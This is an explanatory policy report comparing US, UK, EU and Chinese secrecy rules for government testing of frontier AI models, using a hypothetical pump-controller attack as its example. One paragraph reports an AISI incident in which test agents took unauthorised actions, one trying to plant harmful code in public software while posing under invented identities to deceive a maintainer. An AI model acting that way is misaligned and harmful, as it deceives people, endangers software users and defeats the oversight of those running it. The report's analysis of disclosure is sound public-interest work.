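Freedom of Information requests are supposed to be faster, but agencies often answer them late too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the government's backlog reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, when the Education Department took an average of 171 days to answer even simple requests. Protect Democracy received its refusal in 12 weeks, after suing.

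### What Congress can see

Members of Congress do not need clearances, because their office makes them eligible, but their staff do. In practice, agencies decide what to show members, and usually share classified information only with the committees that oversee the subject. By law, the president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. This plainly covers an NSA hacking technique but might not cover a test of a commercial model for Executive Order 14409, although the committees could ask for the results when they set the NSA's budget. The armed services committees also oversee the NSA, because it is part of the Defense Department. The committees responsible for the Commerce Department have a good claim to see CAISI's results but have less experience of demanding secrets from the NSA.

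Hickok points out that Executive Order 14409 does not require any report to Congress. The order also gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. Committees can still ask for briefings, request an audit or issue subpoenas. In August 2026 Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing reports on the safety of certain models, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In November the White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

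Members of Congress can also make secrets public. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in a debate or hearing, so Senator Mike Gravel could read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting in 1971. Senator Warner had the same protection in June 2026 when he described how Mythos had performed against classified systems, whether or not that information was classified. A chamber can still punish a member who reveals secrets without permission. The Senate's rules let its intelligence committee propose releasing classified information over the president's objection, and the full Senate then decides.

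## Secrecy rules in the United Kingdom, the European Union and China

Other governments also test AI models under their own secrecy rules. If a state body finds that an unreleased frontier model can take over a pump controller that many water companies use, how much the public learns depends on where the testers work.

| | Levels, lowest first | Basis | How long secrecy lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | OFFICIAL, SECRET, TOP SECRET | Government policy | No standard period, but departments need approval to keep records back after 20 years |
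| European Union | Restricted, Confidential, Secret, Top Secret | Security rules of each EU institution | No fixed maximum |
| China | Secret, Highly Secret, Top Secret | Statute | Normally up to 10, 20 or 30 years, depending on the level |

### British classification and the criminal law

The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024) places all British government information in one of three tiers. Most of it is OFFICIAL, which people can read without security vetting. The "information creator", the person in charge of producing or distributing a document, chooses its tier. Only the creator can later change the tier, although other users may challenge it with a reasoned argument. Britain has no equivalent of the American list of subject categories, and it does not reserve classification for officials with written authority.

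A British tester who found the pump attack would mainly have to judge how much harm a leak would do. The policy lists "serious damage" to critical national infrastructure as a reason for SECRET, and puts moderate damage at OFFICIAL. The steps of the attack would probably be SECRET, but the general finding that the model can attack industrial equipment could be OFFICIAL and cleared for release. The document's creator can also mark it EMBARGOED until a stated date, which would suit a flaw with a scheduled repair.

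The policy covers information that officials produce and information that companies and foreign governments entrust to Britain. A British official can therefore mark the government's copy of a developer's report SECRET without first showing that the government owns or controls the information, as American rules require. But the policy is not a statute, so the marking does not by itself restrict the company's own copy.

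For the same reason, ignoring a marking is not automatically a crime. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, most offences require a damaging disclosure about a listed subject, such as defence, intelligence or international relations. The pump attack might fit none of these. It would fit much better under the Act's section on crime, which covers information whose disclosure would be likely to result in an offence, such as hacking a water company. That section applies to civil servants and government contractors and carries a maximum sentence of two years. An engineer at an AI company that lets the government test its model without payment may not count as a contractor. Another section covers people who receive leaked information, including journalists, if they know or should know that passing it on would be damaging. The Act has no public-interest defence.

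The National Security Act 2023 replaced the older Official Secrets Acts on spying. A person who obtains or discloses "protected information" faces up to life in prison if they act for a foreign power or intend to benefit one, and know or should know that their purpose is prejudicial to the United Kingdom. Information is protected if access to it is restricted to safeguard the country's safety or interests, or if it is reasonable to expect such a restriction. The government does not have to own the information or have marked it, so a developer's own unpublished test of the pump attack could qualify. A separate offence of stealing trade secrets for a foreign power carries a maximum of 14 years in prison. Neither offence would apply to a company that openly published its own research with no link to a foreign state.

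British courts are also readier than American ones to stop publication in advance. In the 1980s the government won temporary injunctions against newspapers that reported on *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of the former intelligence officer Peter Wright. The House of Lords refused a permanent ban in 1988, mainly because the book was already on sale abroad. A British judge might therefore block an article on an unrepaired flaw in pump controllers, but would have less reason to do so once the details were online.

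### What the AI Security Institute publishes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. Under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute (2024) announced that it would publish only some of its results and keep details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. It excludes proprietary, sensitive and national security information from what it publishes. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, it also shares its findings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts.

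In 2026 the AI Security Institute published a good deal about named American models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model solved 73% of expert-level hacking problems, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. It failed to complete a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result is only weak evidence of its skill with the equipment itself.

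The institute explained that the simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. It advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep logs. A water company could follow this advice without knowing how any particular attack worked.

A later evaluation compared four American models by name. On average, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert tasks, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The top two scores are too close for their order to mean much. CAISI seems to have stopped publishing comparisons of this kind.

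The two bodies' joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, as published by NIST, compares it with American models without naming them, although AISI named the American models in its own comparison with Chinese models that month. The American pause on reports may explain the omission, but neither body has given a reason. In the joint assessment, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. In a test of building attacks from known flaws, it never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average.

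The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also disclosed its own failures. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes how staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, during a test with internet access and some safety filters off. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them involving Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. In one case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into real public software, using invented identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Publishing this embarrassed both the institute and Anthropic, but it warned other testers.

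AISI's record suggests that it would respond to the pump attack by publishing a score and general advice, privately informing the developer and the controller's maker, and withholding the method. This forecast is based only on what AISI has made public. The institute has acknowledged that it cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material, and outsiders cannot tell how many it withholds or whether those are the most alarming.

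### European Union

EU classified information is material that an EU institution or member state has marked because a leak could harm the interests of the Union or a member state. The European Commission's main security rules date from 2015. The four levels run from information whose release would be disadvantageous to information whose release could cause exceptionally grave harm. Readers need a national security clearance for the upper three. The originator, the body that created the information, must consent before anyone lowers the marking or passes the document to a non-EU country. The originator must also consent before an institution releases a document at the upper three levels in response to a public request.

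Most information about AI models will reach the Commission under a different law, the AI Act of 2024, which makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for supervising general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Commission can also demand documents and access to the model for its own evaluation. Its powers to enforce these duties began in August 2026.

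Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to keep what they learn confidential, including trade secrets, source code and matters of public or national security. This duty is separate from classification. A test report with no classification marking is still confidential under Article 78 when the AI Office holds it, but the developer may publish its own copy.

Under the Commission's code of practice of July 2025, which developers may sign to show that they comply, a signatory gives the AI Office a full report on a model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time it releases the model. It must also report incidents, within two days if the model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach. It publishes a summary of its report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove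 details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

If the AI Office found the pump attack in its own evaluation, it could require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or recall the model, without publishing the method. It could also classify its analysis if a leak would harm the Union. If a French or German intelligence service found the attack instead, national secrecy law would apply, because national security remains each member state's responsibility. The service would have no duty under the Act to tell the EU. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but a commercial model is not exempt just because an intelligence service is one of its customers.

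### China

China's revised Law on Guarding State Secrets took effect on 1 May 2024. It defines state secrets as matters of national security and national interests that, under legal procedures, only a limited group may know for a limited time. These matters include defence, science and technology, and economic development. This is much wider than the American definition of national security, and the law does not require, as American rules do, that the government own, produce or control the information.

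The 2024 revision added "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could have adverse effects if leaked, and it requires state bodies to protect them. It also covers data that become secret when combined, a problem that AI makes worse everywhere. In a criminal case, the secrecy authorities can assess whether the disputed material was a state secret. A researcher may therefore have little certainty in advance about whether material is secret, particularly if it is unmarked.

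A Chinese state laboratory that found the pump attack could classify it as a technological secret or hold it as a work secret. But the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published test results for named Chinese and foreign models, including on cyberattacks, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Such reports show what the state is willing to release, so they are poor evidence of what its security agencies know.

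The flaw in the pump controller would come under a separate rule, in force since September 2021. A company that provides network products in China must report a flaw in one of them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it. Researchers generally may not publish the flaw before the maker has a fix, and they may not give undisclosed details to foreign organisations other than the maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months after the company did not promptly tell it about Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. One of the company's engineers had reported the flaw to the American foundation that maintains the software.

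The 48-hour rule gives the Chinese state early knowledge of many unrepaired flaws. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the ministry shares reports with other bodies, including one linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Their work shows that the state has an opportunity to use the flaws in attacks, but it is much harder to prove that a particular attack began with a company's report. The EU's rule is narrower: since September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn European authorities within 24 hours, but only about flaws that attackers are already exploiting and about severe incidents. AI makes China's broader rule more valuable to the state, because a company that scans its products with a capable model may have hundreds of flaws to report.

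China may also restrict the technology behind AI models. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not using one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft is thus clear on whether remote use is an export, a question the American directive on Anthropic's Fable 5 also raised. It exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Foreign testers could therefore keep examining models whose weights anyone can download, but a Chinese company might need a licence to send them an unreleased one. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed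 technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

### When one ally's secret binds another

Classified information keeps its protection when one government gives it to another. Under the Cabinet Office policy, Britain must protect an ally's document at least as strictly as a British one of equivalent classification if the two countries have a security agreement. British documents sent abroad carry the prefix "UK", partly to keep them from being released under foreign freedom of information laws. The Official Secrets Act covers damaging disclosures of information that another state supplied in confidence, and the fact that the information was confidential can be enough to prove damage.

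Suppose the NSA sends AISI a Secret report on the pump attack. AISI's staff may not publish or confirm it, even if they think British water companies need the warning, because only the Americans can lower the marking. They also may not pass it to Germany without American consent. If the report is for British and American eyes only, a Canadian researcher at AISI cannot read it, whatever her clearance, because such limits depend on nationality. After the cryptographic discovery of December 2026, a British official could confirm that the discovery was valid but referred questions about its origin to the NSA.

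If AISI finds the attack independently, Britain can decide whether to release the result. This becomes difficult, as it does for cleared staff at an AI company, when the same people have also read the American report. AISI could run its tests before reading the report, or assign the testing and the reading to different staff. It could also ask the NSA for a publishable version. Secret information from an ally helps evaluators find dangers, but an institute that values its freedom to publish has some reason to refuse it.

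American secrecy rules can also limit what the EU learns. The code of practice lets a developer remove passages from its report to the AI Office if national security laws that apply to the developer require it. If an American developer's staff knew of the pump attack only from a classified NSA briefing, the developer could leave the attack out of its report, and European officials might not know what was missing.

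A government can keep an ally from finding a model's capabilities and vulnerabilities without classifying any information, by delaying the ally's access to the model. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 not to give AISI new models until American officials had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, although it had allowed the institute to test Mythos 5, which was also restricted to selected American organisations.

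The administration reversed the request in October, according to a newspaper report cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" of testing the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). His caution is sensible, since Britain's access depends on voluntary agreements and American goodwill.

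National AI institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its known work is mostly on methods. According to the AI Security Institute, members ran a joint test of AI agents in 2025 and met in Seoul in 2026 to discuss good practice in evaluation. Britain also agreed with Australia's institute in May 2026 to share research findings, and issued a joint statement with Germany in June.

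The network has published no procedure for exchanging classified results or for settling a dispute over whether a member may publish. A common procedure would be hard to write because no single security agreement covers all the founding members, which include close intelligence partners such as Britain, Canada and Australia, but also Kenya, Singapore and the EU. Governments therefore probably share classified results in pairs, often through intelligence agencies, and use the network for what they can discuss openly. An institute without access to those results could spend weeks testing a model for a danger that another member has already confirmed.
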